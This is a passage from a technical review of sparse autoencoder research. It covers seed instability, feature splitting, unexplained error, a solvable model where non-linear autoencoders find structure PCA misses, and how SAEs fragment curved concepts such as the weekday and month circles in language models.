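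Peng and colleagues also looked for known hierarchies: the first one or two letters of words, the continents and countries of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each category, they chose the single latent that best identified its members in one part of the data and tested it on the rest. Average accuracy was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 atoms at every level, so the larger SAEs did not lose broad categories as they gained narrow ones. In the largest Gemini SAE, they also found about 115,000 pairs in which a broad latent was usually active whenever a narrower one was. Some of these pairs link into chains, such as one from food to potatoes to hash browns.

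For the cities, the researchers had to embed questions such as "what continent is [city] in", because no SAE could reliably identify the continent from the name alone. The latents therefore depend partly on what information the text leads the model to represent.

All of this evidence comes from embedding models, which produce one vector for a whole text. A chat model's intermediate layers produce a vector for every token, and later layers use those vectors to compute the next word. The intermediate vectors may hold temporary results that a finished embedding doesn't need. Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream as a natural next test. Their experiments measure agreement between dictionaries without intervening on a model, so they cannot show that a network uses the atoms.

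### Different seeds, different atoms

SAEs agree less when trained on language models' own layers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a single latent in the other SAE. SAEs with about 32,000 latents, trained on an MLP in the small model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Even among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the others.

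Many of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the most similar latent in the other SAE activated on fragments of words. A single SAE therefore misses some interpretable latents, and a clear label is not evidence that a latent is one of the network's basic units. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

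Peng and colleagues reply that an SAE can be unstable overall and still contain a stable core. In their test with new seeds, the share of matching atoms fell from 91.8% to 54.5% as the SAEs grew, but the number of matching atoms rose from 470 to 17,856. Both teams also found that frequent latents tend to be stable. This fits the recovery principle, though Paulo and Belrose found some frequent latents that were unstable.

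The unstable latents seem to matter less to the network. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that stable latents carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Most unstable latents respond to rare surface patterns in the text and have little effect individually, but groups of them span low-dimensional subspaces that reappear across seeds. This supports the idea of a stable core, but it fits poorly with a theory in which each feature has a single direction, because the data may determine a subspace without determining any particular atoms within it. A later section on curved concepts offers a geometric explanation.

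*From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) suggests that SAEs may also disagree because their encoders and training are imperfect, even if the sparse codes themselves are unique. If so, better optimisation should make them agree more. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training did increase agreement, but also that SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty agreed more than the newer top-k SAEs.

### Why broad latents split

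Feature splitting also seems to be a problem for the atomic theory. As an SAE grows, narrower latents replace a broad one. If atoms exist, a larger SAE should
 keep the ones the smaller SAE found and add new ones.

Peng and colleagues explain splitting by saying that small SAEs learn "molecules", which are mixtures of atoms that often occur together. Suppose that every text about pets activates a "pet" atom and either a "dog" or a "cat" atom:

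- With room for one latent, the SAE learns mostly "pet" with a little "dog" and "cat", and the latent is active on all the texts.
- With room for two, it learns "pet + dog" and "pet + cat". These reconstruct every text exactly, but no latent is active on all of them.
- With room for three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately, and the broad latent returns.

The pattern appeared in the Gemini SAEs for words beginning with "a". With 512 atoms, the best latent for the letter responded to 96% of words beginning with "ab" and 99% of those beginning with "as". These figures fell to 24% and 39% with 2,048 atoms, then rose to 95% and 98% with 131,072. Similarly, one latent in the SAE with 4,096 atoms responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, while the largest SAE had a separate latent for each.

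Sparsity also matters in this example, because the two-latent solution uses one active latent per text while the three-latent solution uses two. An SAE that permits too few active latents will therefore tend to learn molecules, even if it has enough latents in total to represent the atoms. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest ones, the dip in the middle disappeared.

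This account of splitting is reasonable but hard to refute. The theory does not say how large an SAE has to be, so one can attribute any remaining split to too few atoms or the wrong sparsity. The researchers also used the latents of their largest SAE as stand-ins for atoms, and an even larger SAE might split those too.

Hierarchies also weaken the uniqueness result. If "dog" never occurs without "pet", then

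pet + dog = 2 × pet + (dog − pet)

and both sides use two atoms with non-negative weights. The data cannot show whether the narrower atom is "dog" or "dog − pet", although both are active on the same texts. Peng and colleagues' theorem for hierarchies accordingly guarantees only that an SAE recovers when each latent is active. That is enough for labelling, but the two atoms would have different effects in a steering experiment.

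### The error that remains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the part of each activation that SAEs leave unexplained. They used published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and fitted a linear map that predicts an SAE's error, x − x̂, from the activation x. Depending on the SAE, the map explained 15–72% of the variance in the error. Another linear fit explained 70–95% of the variation in the error's squared length, so the size of the error is largely predictable from the activation.

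For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 latents active per token, they fitted the unexplained variance as

0.186 + 2.708 m^(−0.317)

where m is the number of atoms. This gives 31% for 16,384 atoms and 22% for about a million, and it never falls below 18.6%. Adding the linear prediction of the error to the SAE's reconstruction lowered the unexplained variance to about 12% at every size. Larger SAEs reduced only the linearly predictable part.

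A linearly predictable error is not a serious problem for linear reconstruction, because it could consist of atoms the SAE has not yet learned, or of directions active on most tokens, which a sparse code describes badly. The other 12%, the non-linear part, is harder to explain. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the two parts of the error, the SAE for the non-linear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. Restoring either part to the running model improved its predictions roughly in proportion to the part's size, so the non-linear part is not harmless noise. They conclude that it probably does not consist of linear features that a larger SAE would learn.

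But non-linear error can come from the SAE, so it does not imply that the network's representation is non-linear. The error is x − x̂, where x is the activation and x̂ is the SAE's output. A linear map from x can predict x exactly, so any part of the error it cannot predict must come from x̂. An SAE switches latents on and off, so it can produce this kind of error even if the activations are exact sparse sums. The non-linear part also shrank when more latents were active, which fits Peng and colleagues' view that many SAEs are too sparse.

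The amortisation gap explains little of the SAEs' unexplained variance. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that searches for a better code with the same atoms and the same number of active latents. This reduced the total unexplained variance by only 3–5% and left the non-linear part almost unchanged. Either the SAEs had learned the wrong atoms, as in the FISTA simulations, or no dictionary fits the activations well at that sparsity. A better training method could solve the first problem, but the second would require denser codes or a different kind of decoder.

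## A model where a non-linear autoencoder finds what PCA cannot

Nobody knows the true atoms of a language model, so it is hard to check whether a method has found them. Artificial data with known structure avoid this problem. In *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026) constructed data with two known directions, one of which PCA cannot find. They worked out when a single-neuron autoencoder finds both, and showed that its reconstruction error is still higher than PCA's.

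### Uncorrelated but dependent

Take four equally likely data points with coordinates s and t:

(−2, 1), (0, −1), (0, −1), (2, 1)

s determines t, which is 1 if s is ±2 and −1 if s is 0. Yet the two are uncorrelated, because the average of s × t is (−2 + 0 + 0 + 2)/4 = 0. The dependence appears only in higher-order statistics, such as the average of s²t, which is (4 + 0 + 0 + 4)/4 = 2.

PCA makes no use of s²t. With a single atom w of length 1, it reconstructs x as (w · x)w, and its average squared error on centred data is

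E‖x‖² − E[(w · x)²]

which is the total variance minus the variance along w. Both terms depend only on the covariance matrix. If t were instead a coin flip unrelated to s, the variances would still be 2 and 1 and the correlation would still be zero, so PCA would return the same atom, (1, 0). Every method that uses only means and covariances (a second-order method) has this limit.

Real activations can contain patterns that covariance does not capture. GPT-2 arranges the days of the week roughly as seven evenly spaced points on a circle, and the coordinates of such points are uncorrelated. PCA can find the plane of the circle if the points vary enough within it, but it would find the same plane for a shapeless cloud with the same covariance.

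### A direction hidden in the noise

In two dimensions, PCA could simply keep both coordinates. Conde Mendes and colleagues made the problem harder by hiding t among many dimensions of noise. Each data point is

x = su + S(tv + ε)

where u and v are fixed, nearly perpendicular directions of length about 1, and ε is Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every direction. The numbers s and t are the two latent factors, which change from one data point to the next. The matrix S divides the component along v by √(1 + E[t²]), which makes the variance along v equal to that of pure noise.

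In the main example, s has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and t is −√2 if s lies within about 0.67 of zero and +√2 otherwise. As with the four points, t is positive when s is far from zero. The variance is 2 along u and 1 in every perpendicular direction, so PCA finds u but cannot distinguish v from the other directions perpendicular to u. The average of s²t, however, is about 1.2.

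The researchers classify such data by the correlation exponent, the smallest k for which the average of sᵏt is not zero. An exponent of 1 means that s and t are correlated. *Sliding down the stairs* (2024) points out that the covariance then reveals the hidden direction. The main example has an exponent of 2. Some kinds of dependence have no finite exponent. For example, if t is |s| multiplied by a random sign, the average of sᵏt is zero for every k. The researchers leave such cases open.

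### What one neuron learns

The autoencoder has one atom, w, and reconstructs x as

x̂ = w σ(w · x)

where σ is a fixed function. If σ(h) = h, training gives PCA with one atom. If σ is a ReLU, the model is an SAE with a single latent, no bias and no sparsity penalty, whose encoder and decoder share the same weights. Its decoder is linear, so the advantage over PCA comes entirely from the non-linear encoder.

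With a ReLU and an atom w of length 1, the average error is E‖x‖² minus the average of (w · x)², where points with negative w · x count as zero. Training therefore maximises this one-sided average, which the covariance does not determine. For the four points, it is 1 along (1, 0) and reaches its maximum of 1.25 along (2, 1)/√5, so the best atom tilts towards t. If t were an independent coin flip, the data would be symmetric and the best atom would be (1, 0), as in PCA.

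In d dimensions, a random starting atom has an overlap of only about 1/√d with u and with v. Conde Mendes and colleagues analysed gradient descent with very small steps and unlimited data. For an exponent of 2, the overlaps at first change at approximately these rates:

rate of change of w · u ≈ a (w · u)

rate of change of w · v ≈ c (w · u)²

Both constants depend on σ, and c is also proportional to the average of s²t. If a is positive, the overlap with u grows exponentially, and a non-zero c then makes w align with v as well. Both overlaps reach a fixed size in a time proportional to log d, because quadrupling the number of dimensions halves the starting overlaps and so adds only one more doubling.

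The researchers proved general conditions for this to happen and applied them to common choices of σ:

| Function σ | Finds u | Finds v, exponent 2 | Finds v, exponent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Yes | No | No |
| ReLU | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| tanh | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| ELU, Swish, sigmoid, GELU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Square | No | No | No |

The difference between ReLU and tanh comes from symmetry. Since tanh(−h) = −tanh(h), the error is the same for x and −x, so statistics of odd order such as s²t have no influence. For a ReLU, the one-sided average is ½(E[h²] + E[h|h|]), where h = w · x. The first term is the ordinary variance and the second changes sign when x is replaced by −x, so s³t, which has even order, has no influence. A non-linear function therefore helps only if it suits the dependence in the data.

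The theorem covers only the early part of training, and it assumes an atom of fixed length and a smooth σ (for ReLU, a smooth approximation). It guarantees that the atom's overlap with v does not vanish as d grows, but not that the overlap is large. The learned atom is a single vector with components along both u and v. Someone who saw only that vector could not tell that the data had two factors, so recovery in this sense is much weaker than finding two separate atoms.

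### How much data it takes

In the main example, PCA starts to find u once the number of data points n exceeds d. Approximate message passing, an algorithm that is given the distribution of s and t, starts to find both u and v at the same threshold. The non-linear autoencoders need more data than PCA to find u, but n still only has to grow in proportion to d. At n = 1.7d, the ReLU autoencoder's overlap with v was still no better than chance.

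The predictions for finite data come from the replica method of statistical physics, which is not rigorous. In the main example, they agreed well with simulations in 2,000 dimensions. Predictions for an ordinary tanh were wrong when data were scarce, so the main results use tanh(h/4).

The link between the factors greatly reduces the number of examples needed to detect the hidden direction. When s and t are independent, *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently* (Székely and Bardone, 2023) found that neural networks need on the order of d² examples. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (2025) cites the same order for efficient algorithms for finding non-Gaussian directions, although about d examples would be enough with unlimited computing power. For the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, d² is about 5.3 million.

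### Lower error, worse recovery

PCA's lower error follows from geometry. For an atom w of length 1 and any coefficient z,

‖x − zw‖² = ‖x − (w · x)w‖² + (z − w · x)²

The linear autoencoder uses z = w · x, which makes the last term zero. Any other function for z can only add error, and PCA also chooses the direction that minimizes the remaining error. On the four points, PCA has an average error of 1 and the best ReLU autoencoder has 1.75, although only the ReLU autoencoder's atom contains any of t.

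Conde Mendes and colleagues confirmed this ranking on two million new data points. They then used each atom to predict the sign of x · v. The linear autoencoder did no better than chance, while the autoencoders that had found v made substantially fewer errors. The ranking also didn't match how well the non-linear autoencoders predicted the sign. With enough data, ReLU predicted it better than ELU despite having a higher test loss. Adding a second neuron lowered the loss for every activation function they tried, but slightly reduced the overlap with u and v.

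The differences in loss are tiny compared with the total loss. With d = 2,000, the average of ‖x‖² is 2,001, and the best single atom reduces this by only 2. Every autoencoder with one neuron therefore leaves about 99.9% of the variance unexplained, whereas SAEs often explain 70–90%. The prediction task favours the non-linear models because v defines the labels. A task based on u would have favoured PCA, which finds u with less data. For the reported results, the researchers also averaged data points with the same label, in batches of 100, before classifying them, which removes much of the noise.

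### Reconstruction error on real activations

PCA has the smallest squared error of any linear factorisation of the same size, so the geometric argument extends to any number of atoms. PCA's slightly lower error than NMF's on ResNet50 is therefore not evidence that it found better concepts.

This argument does not apply to SAEs with more atoms than dimensions, because PCA with a full set of atoms has no error. But reconstruction error can be misleading there for other reasons. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated data from 50 perpendicular features, with about 11 active at a time, and trained an SAE that could use only 5 latents on average. Its error was 2.73, while an SAE with the true features as atoms and the same limit had an error of 4.88. The trained SAE achieved the lower error by mixing features that tend to occur together. When the limit matched the true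 average number of active features, training recovered the features exactly, so low error is better evidence of correct features when the sparsity is right.

Even with the correct sparsity, an SAE can explain most of the variance and still miss most of the features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. They gave the SAEs the correct number of atoms and active latents. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but the top-k SAE recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%. On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, SAEs whose atoms had to stay close to random starting directions explained only about 6% less variance than ordinary ones.

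Nor does PCA's failure show that real activations require a non-linear code. Independent component analysis (ICA) first rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, which leaves PCA nothing to work with, and then looks for directions whose values are not normally distributed. Its code is still a linear function of the centred activation. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, applied it to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, after scaling each activation to length 1. The directions it found were far less Gaussian than random ones, and human annotators could label 142 of 150 randomly chosen components. ICA also beat PCA at sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents predict a known property, and was competitive with published SAEs. Its main weakness is that, as Barez and colleagues point out, classical ICA assumes independent factors and no more of them than dimensions.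 (Bilinear autoencoders, covered later, use higher-order structure differently, by reconstructing products of coordinates.)

Liu and Han's results show that language model activations contain structure that covariances miss, but they don't show that this structure takes the form assumed in the solvable model. In that model, a hidden factor depends on a single visible one, and the noise is the same in every direction. Conde Mendes and colleagues did not fit the model to a network's activations, and they describe the single neuron and the specific kind of dependence as limitations. Their thresholds are therefore little guide to how many activations an SAE needs. A more direct test would train the same autoencoder on real activations and on Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance. Any latent that appears reliably only with the real activations would have to depend on more than second-order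 statistics.

Theory for larger autoencoders does not yet establish which latent factor they learn. Das, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear and Overcomplete Regimes*, studied autoencoders that compress each data point to one number but have a wide non-linear encoder and decoder. They proved that, over a fixed training time, the reconstruction error of a network with N neurons in each part differs from that of an infinitely wide one by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√N. They have no theorem about which latent factor the number represents. That question is also harder to pose for such models, because a flexible decoder can undo a distortion of the code, so many codes can give the same reconstruction.

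## How sparse autoencoders represent curved concepts

GPT-2's representations of the seven weekdays lie on a circle. A single direction can only give each day a position on a line, which loses the fact that Sunday is next to Monday. An SAE represents activations using single directions with non-negative weights, so it needs several latents to cover the circle. How it divides the circle among them determines what each latent means and whether two training runs produce the same latents.

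### Circles for weekdays and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature reducible if some rotation of its coordinates splits it into two independent parts, or into two parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent, and a text about one breed of dog rarely activates the feature for another breed. A circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two values, and both coordinates are non-zero almost everywhere.

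To find candidates, the researchers clustered SAE atoms by cosine similarity, reconstructed activations from one cluster at a time, and plotted the results. Three of the 1,000 clusters in GPT-2 showed items in order around a circle, one each for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. These clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively, on a combined score for irreducibility. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. The largest principal component usually measured intensity, so the full shape is closer to a cone than to a flat circle. The researchers found few other shapes they could interpret, and they could not say whether such shapes are rare or their method missed them.

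"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" tested whether the circles representing weekdays and months affect a model's answers, using prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B solved 29 of 49 weekday problems and 143 of 144 month problems, and Mistral 7B solved 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8 and 10.

To intervene on the day, they fitted a linear map from the activation's top five principal components at the day's token to each day's point on a unit circle. To change Monday to Friday, they inserted Friday's point and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a Friday prompt. When they tried points all over the plane, the answer depended mainly on the angle. Intervening on the plane they had found by clustering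 SAE atoms also worked. In layer 8 of Mistral, this left the new answer's logit 2.01 above the original answer's on average, compared with 2.58 for the fitted plane. When they reused the planes in layer 6, the SAE plane still gave a gap of 2.32, but the fitted plane had no effect.

Engels (2025) concludes in *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders* that the circles refute the one-dimensional version of the linear representation hypothesis. Although the circles are good evidence against it, they do not show how the model gets its answers. The position on the circle is enough to determine the day, but this does not establish that the model calculates by moving around the circle. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) grade evidence in a similar way, from showing that a feature is present in the activations to explaining the computation.

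Later work suggests that the stronger claim is false for at least one model. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B represents the month on a circle at the month's own token but adds months as it adds ordinary numbers. For "six months after August", it computes 6 + 8 = 14 in layer 18 and later converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation into a plain addition prompt, the model answered 14 or 114 in over 60% of cases and never named a month. They could reliably read a circle for the resulting month only from layers 22–25. The addition also uses circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 rather than 12. Both findings can be true, because moving a point on the month circle changes one of the numbers to be added.

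### A wider set of shapes

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined nine concepts in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Days formed a circle, years a helix, places a branching tree, and colours a bowl with hue running around it. The other five, including temperature and age, each varied along a single, possibly curved, line.

To test whether the shapes affect the model's predictions, researchers moved an activation in small steps from the average position for one range of values to the average position for the next range. For temperature, the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly" and "hot" changed smoothly. This shows that the model uses position along the path when it predicts words. It does not show that a curved path works better than a straight one between the same two ends, a question that a later section examines.

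### Covering a circle with non-negative weights

An SAE needs more atoms than PCA to represent a circle centered at zero, because it can only combine atoms with non-negative weights. The points on a circle of radius 1 are x = (cos θ, sin θ). PCA describes them exactly with the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the code (cos θ, sin θ), but each coordinate of the code is negative on half of the circle. With non-negative weights, two atoms reach only the wedge between them, which covers less than half of the circle.

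Three atoms spaced 120° apart are enough, because every point lies between two of them. If the first atom is at 0° and the second at 120°, the code for an angle θ in between is

z₁ = (2/√3) sin(120° − θ), z₂ = (2/√3) sin θ, z₃ = 0

At 0° the code is (1, 0, 0), and at 60° it is (1, 1, 0). Each latent is zero on the third of the circle opposite its atom. The three atoms sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three weights would leave the point unchanged but make every latent active. A sparsity penalty discourages this.

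Now suppose only one latent may be active at a time. If the nearest atom is at an angle φ from the point, the best weight is cos φ and the error is sin φ. With m evenly spaced atoms, φ is at most π/m, so the worst error is sin(π/m). This is 0.43 for seven atoms, and getting it below 0.1 takes 32. If the weight could be negative, each atom could also represent points on the opposite side of the circle, and 16 would be enough.

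| Signs allowed | Latents active at once | Atoms needed | Where each latent is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Up to 2 | 2 for an exact fit | Almost everywhere |
| Non-negative | Up to 2 | 3 for an exact fit | Two thirds of the circle |
| Both | 1 | 16 for an error below 0.1 | Two opposite arcs of 11° |
| Non-negative | 1 | 32 for an error below 0.1 | One arc of 11° |

Non-negativity and sparsity therefore both push a dictionary to split a curve into pieces. For example, activations for the days of the week cluster near the corners of a heptagon, so seven atoms, one per day, could reproduce a perfect heptagon without error. Each latent would look like a separate concept, and only the angles between the atoms would show the order of the days.

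A penalty on the sum of the code is lower with more atoms, even though three atoms already fit a circle perfectly. If each point uses its two neighbouring atoms, the average sum of the weights for m atoms is (m/π) tan(π/m). This is 1.65 for three atoms, 1.27 for four and 1.07 for seven, and it approaches 1 as m grows. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) observed this effect in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. When they trained ReLU SAEs on a circle, the total loss kept falling as the SAEs added latents with narrower ranges, and it levelled off only after dozens of latents.

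On a circle, each latent's response, ReLU(w · x + c), is a cosine of the angle, shifted up or down and cut off at zero. *Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms* (2019) derives the same truncated cosines as the best way for many artificial neurons to cover a circle under a different objective. Place cells in the hippocampus also show this arrangement, with each cell responding to one area of an animal's surroundings.

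Michaud and colleagues worried that common curves could use up latents that would otherwise represent rarer concepts. In one simulation, a single very common curve took up so many latents that an SAE with 100 million of them learned only 3 million features. This happens if the benefit of dividing the curve more finely declines more slowly than the frequency of the remaining concepts. They could not tell whether this happens in real SAEs. When they let the points' distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, their SAEs no longer divided the circle into many pieces. This is probably because a latent with a fixed negative c is active on a wider arc when the activation is longer, so its arc cannot stay narrow at every distance. Weekday activations in GPT-2 also vary in intensity, which may limit the problem there.

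### Capture, shattering and dilution

To extend the argument beyond circles, Bhalla and colleagues assume that an activation is a sum of positions on several curves or surfaces:

x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ)

An additive mixture of manifolds represents an activation as a sum of contributions from the few concepts present in the input. The i-th concept has position mᵢ on its shape, and the function fᵢ maps that position to a point in activation space. If every shape is a ray from zero, the model becomes the linear representation hypothesis. It is proposed as a case precise enough to analyse, without the claim that networks satisfy it.

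The number of atoms a shape needs depends on the dimension k of the smallest flat subspace that contains it. A circle has one degree of freedom but k = 2, and one version of the torus (the surface of a doughnut) has two degrees of freedom but k = 4.

An SAE captures a shape if a single group of at most k latents reconstructs every point on it to within a small error, so that the same few latents act as coordinates for the whole shape. In shattering, different points activate almost entirely different latents, as in the single-latent code for the circle. Dilution lies between capture and shattering. Each point activates several latents, and neighbouring points share latents, but no group of k latents covers the whole shape.

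Their subspace recovery theorem gives conditions for capture:

1. The shape lies in a flat subspace of k dimensions, and some k atoms in the dictionary span exactly that subspace.
2. The cosine similarity between any two atoms in the dictionary is less than 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value.
3. The SAE reconstructs every point on the shape with an error of at most λ.

An idealised search algorithm that computes codes with this dictionary then captures the shape with an error proportional to λ.

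The theorem gives little evidence about whether trained SAEs achieve capture. It assumes that the right atoms are already in the dictionary, and it replaces the SAE's encoder with the search algorithm, which leaves out the amortisation gap. It also allows negative weights. For a circle, the second condition requires every similarity to be below ⅓ in absolute value, but three atoms 120° apart have similarities of −½. No set of atoms in the plane can both meet this condition and cover a circle centred on zero with non-negative weights. An SAE's constant term b could shift the circle so that two atoms can cover it with non-negative weights, but b is the same for every input, including inputs unrelated to the concept.

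A sparse autoencoder could instead use its atoms as landmark points on the shapes and reconstruct each activation as a weighted average of nearby landmarks. Bhalla and colleagues prove that such landmarks cannot separate concepts that occur together. If an activation is the sum of a day and a month, each landmark stands for one day-month pair. Covering every pair would take 84 landmarks, whereas giving each day and each month its own direction would take 19 directions.

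### Tests on artificial shapes and on Llama

Bhalla and colleagues first tested SAEs on synthetic shapes. They placed 48 shapes in a 128-dimensional space, six each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. Each data point was the sum of random positions on four shapes, plus a little noise. They trained top-k SAEs with 512 atoms on two million points and varied the number of active latents from 3 to 25.

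For each shape, they picked the atoms whose directions explained most of its variance, kept only the corresponding latents, and measured how much of the shape those latents captured. The SAEs shattered the shapes when too few latents were active, and redundant latents responded to every point when too many were. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active latents. That is surprisingly few, because four shapes drawn at random from this collection span 10.5 dimensions on average. Even the best setting is therefore unlikely to have completely captured all four shapes in a data point.

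They then trained SAEs on 500 million tokens of activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. The SAEs had about 32,000 or 65,000 latents and came in five architectures, including ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty and top-k SAEs. For the main analysis, they kept only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. None of the architectures produced compact capture. The reconstruction of a shape kept improving as they added latents, and levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the number of dimensions needed to contain the shape.

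Individual latents responded to limited parts of a shape. On the years curve, their activity rose and fell smoothly, and neighbouring latents overlapped. Most SAEs had latents for the last digit of the year, which became active every ten years, as well as latents that carried information about the decade. A last-digit latent does not specify the decade, so identifying a year requires several latents. On the weekday circle, different latents dominated near different days. Top-k SAEs divided the surrounding space among the latents by angle, while SAEs with a sparsity penalty divided it along straight lines.

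Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current SAEs dilute concepts. The comparison with k is strict, because a non-negative code needs more than k atoms for a shape such as a circle around zero. But one or two extra atoms per shape would not explain a plateau far beyond k.

### Finding the latents that belong together

If a concept is spread over many latents, researchers have to work out which latents belong to it. Engels and colleagues did this by grouping atoms that point in similar directions. This works if a curve has many atoms, because each atom is similar to its neighbours and the whole set is linked through them. It fails for three atoms 120° apart, because no two of them point in similar directions.

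Bhalla and colleagues looked at which latents are active together instead. They recorded each latent as sᵢ = 1 if active and −1 if not, and fitted the probability of each pattern as

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where the first sum runs over pairs of latents. Physicists know this as the Ising model, which describes magnets whose atoms point up or down. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two latents when the states of all the others are known. Suppose that A tends to be active with B, and B with C. A and C will then be correlated, but their coupling is zero if B fully explains the correlation.

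Couplings are positive in capture, because the same latents are always active together, and negative in shattering, because the latents replace each other along the curve. The method therefore groups latents by the size of their couplings, ignoring the sign. It then checks whether a few dimensions describe most of each group's activity. Dilution is the hardest case because it mixes positive and negative couplings, which blurs the boundaries between groups.

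On the artificial data, the groups matched the true shapes most clearly with around 8 to 16 active latents. For Llama, the researchers compared five similarity measures on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings separated the three concepts well, and so did a simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, but similarity of direction did not. The comparison used only nine latents, chosen in advance, so it is weak evidence for preferring the more complicated Ising model.

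Without labels, the full procedure found groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group that nobody had looked for, whose shape follows the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts. Steering along this shape would show whether the model uses it.

Bhalla and colleagues still call the method "a workaround, not a solution". Many latents respond to parts of several concepts, which obscures the pattern of joint activity, and no grouping can be better than the latents it starts from. They would prefer models that treat geometric objects as units from the start. Fel, Kowal and Byun propose one such family, which uses whole subspaces instead of single directions. The next two sections cover models built from curved latents and from local regions.

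### What the scattered latents preserve

If an SAE reconstructs an activation accurately, its latents must together contain the activation's position on each curve, so the researchers do not conclude that SAEs have failed. The curve is not visible in any single latent, but when Bhalla and colleagues projected activations onto the subspace spanned by three latents for days or for colours, the original shape reappeared. The success of the SAE plane in Engels and colleagues' intervention also supports the view that the latents capture the curve together.

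This defence depends on how well the SAE reconstructs the particular concept, which the total variance explained does not show.

Single latents can also help find the ends of a scale. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, an account of this research for a general audience, describes a latent labeled "Cold weather and its effects" that responds at one end of the temperature curve and a latent for extreme heat that responds at the other. Both labels are accurate, but a reader cannot tell from either that the two latents belong to one continuous scale.

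Steering with one latent is riskier. Suppose an activation is at Tuesday's position on a unit circle and a researcher adds one unit of Monday's atom. The new point lies in the direction halfway between the two days but 1.8 times as far from the centre, where the model's activations may never fall in ordinary use. To reach Monday, the researcher would also have to subtract Tuesday's atom. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is one reason steering with individual latents often works badly.

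### A geometric explanation of instability

Curved concepts may also help explain why SAEs with different random seeds learn different atoms. If the data cover a circle evenly, three evenly spaced atoms represent it equally well in any rotation. If a second run learns atoms rotated by 60° from the first run's, each atom's closest match has a cosine similarity of only 0.5. At the usual threshold of 0.7, all three would count as unstable, even though both runs found the same plane.

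Comparisons of Bhalla and colleagues' SAEs fit this account. The atoms of different SAEs aligned only weakly, as did their activity on random text, but their activity aligned strongly on inputs from a particular curve.

But a circle alone cannot explain much instability. If there are four or more evenly spaced atoms in each run, every atom is within 45° of one from the other run. Their similarity is then at least 0.707, which counts as a match, so finely divided circles should look stable. Atoms from two runs can differ more when the shape occupies more dimensions.

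Gerasimov and colleagues found shared subspaces among the unstable latents of 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2, and these subspaces may be an example. The researchers also built artificial data with features confined to a low-dimensional subspace, and SAEs recovered the subspace but not the individual features. This mechanism can therefore make latents unstable, but how much of the instability in language models it explains is unknown. In GPT-2, the unstable atoms effectively occupied 59–65% of the layer's dimensions, compared with 80–81% for the stable ones. That is still hundreds of dimensions, far more than a circle or a helix needs. Many unstable latents also respond to surface patterns such as punctuation, which are not obviously positions on a curve.

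### Fragmented concepts in pictures

SAEs can also represent a single visual concept with different latents in different patches of a picture. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (October 2026) describes latents for grass or a staircase whose heat maps have holes where other latents activate instead. The study attributes this partly to the training objective, which adds up a separate loss for each patch. Like NMF on flattened activations, this objective doesn't take into account how the patches are arranged, so it doesn't reward using the same latent throughout an object. Yet in DINOv2, the vision transformer discussed earlier, a patch's neighbours predict its activation better than random patches from the same picture do.

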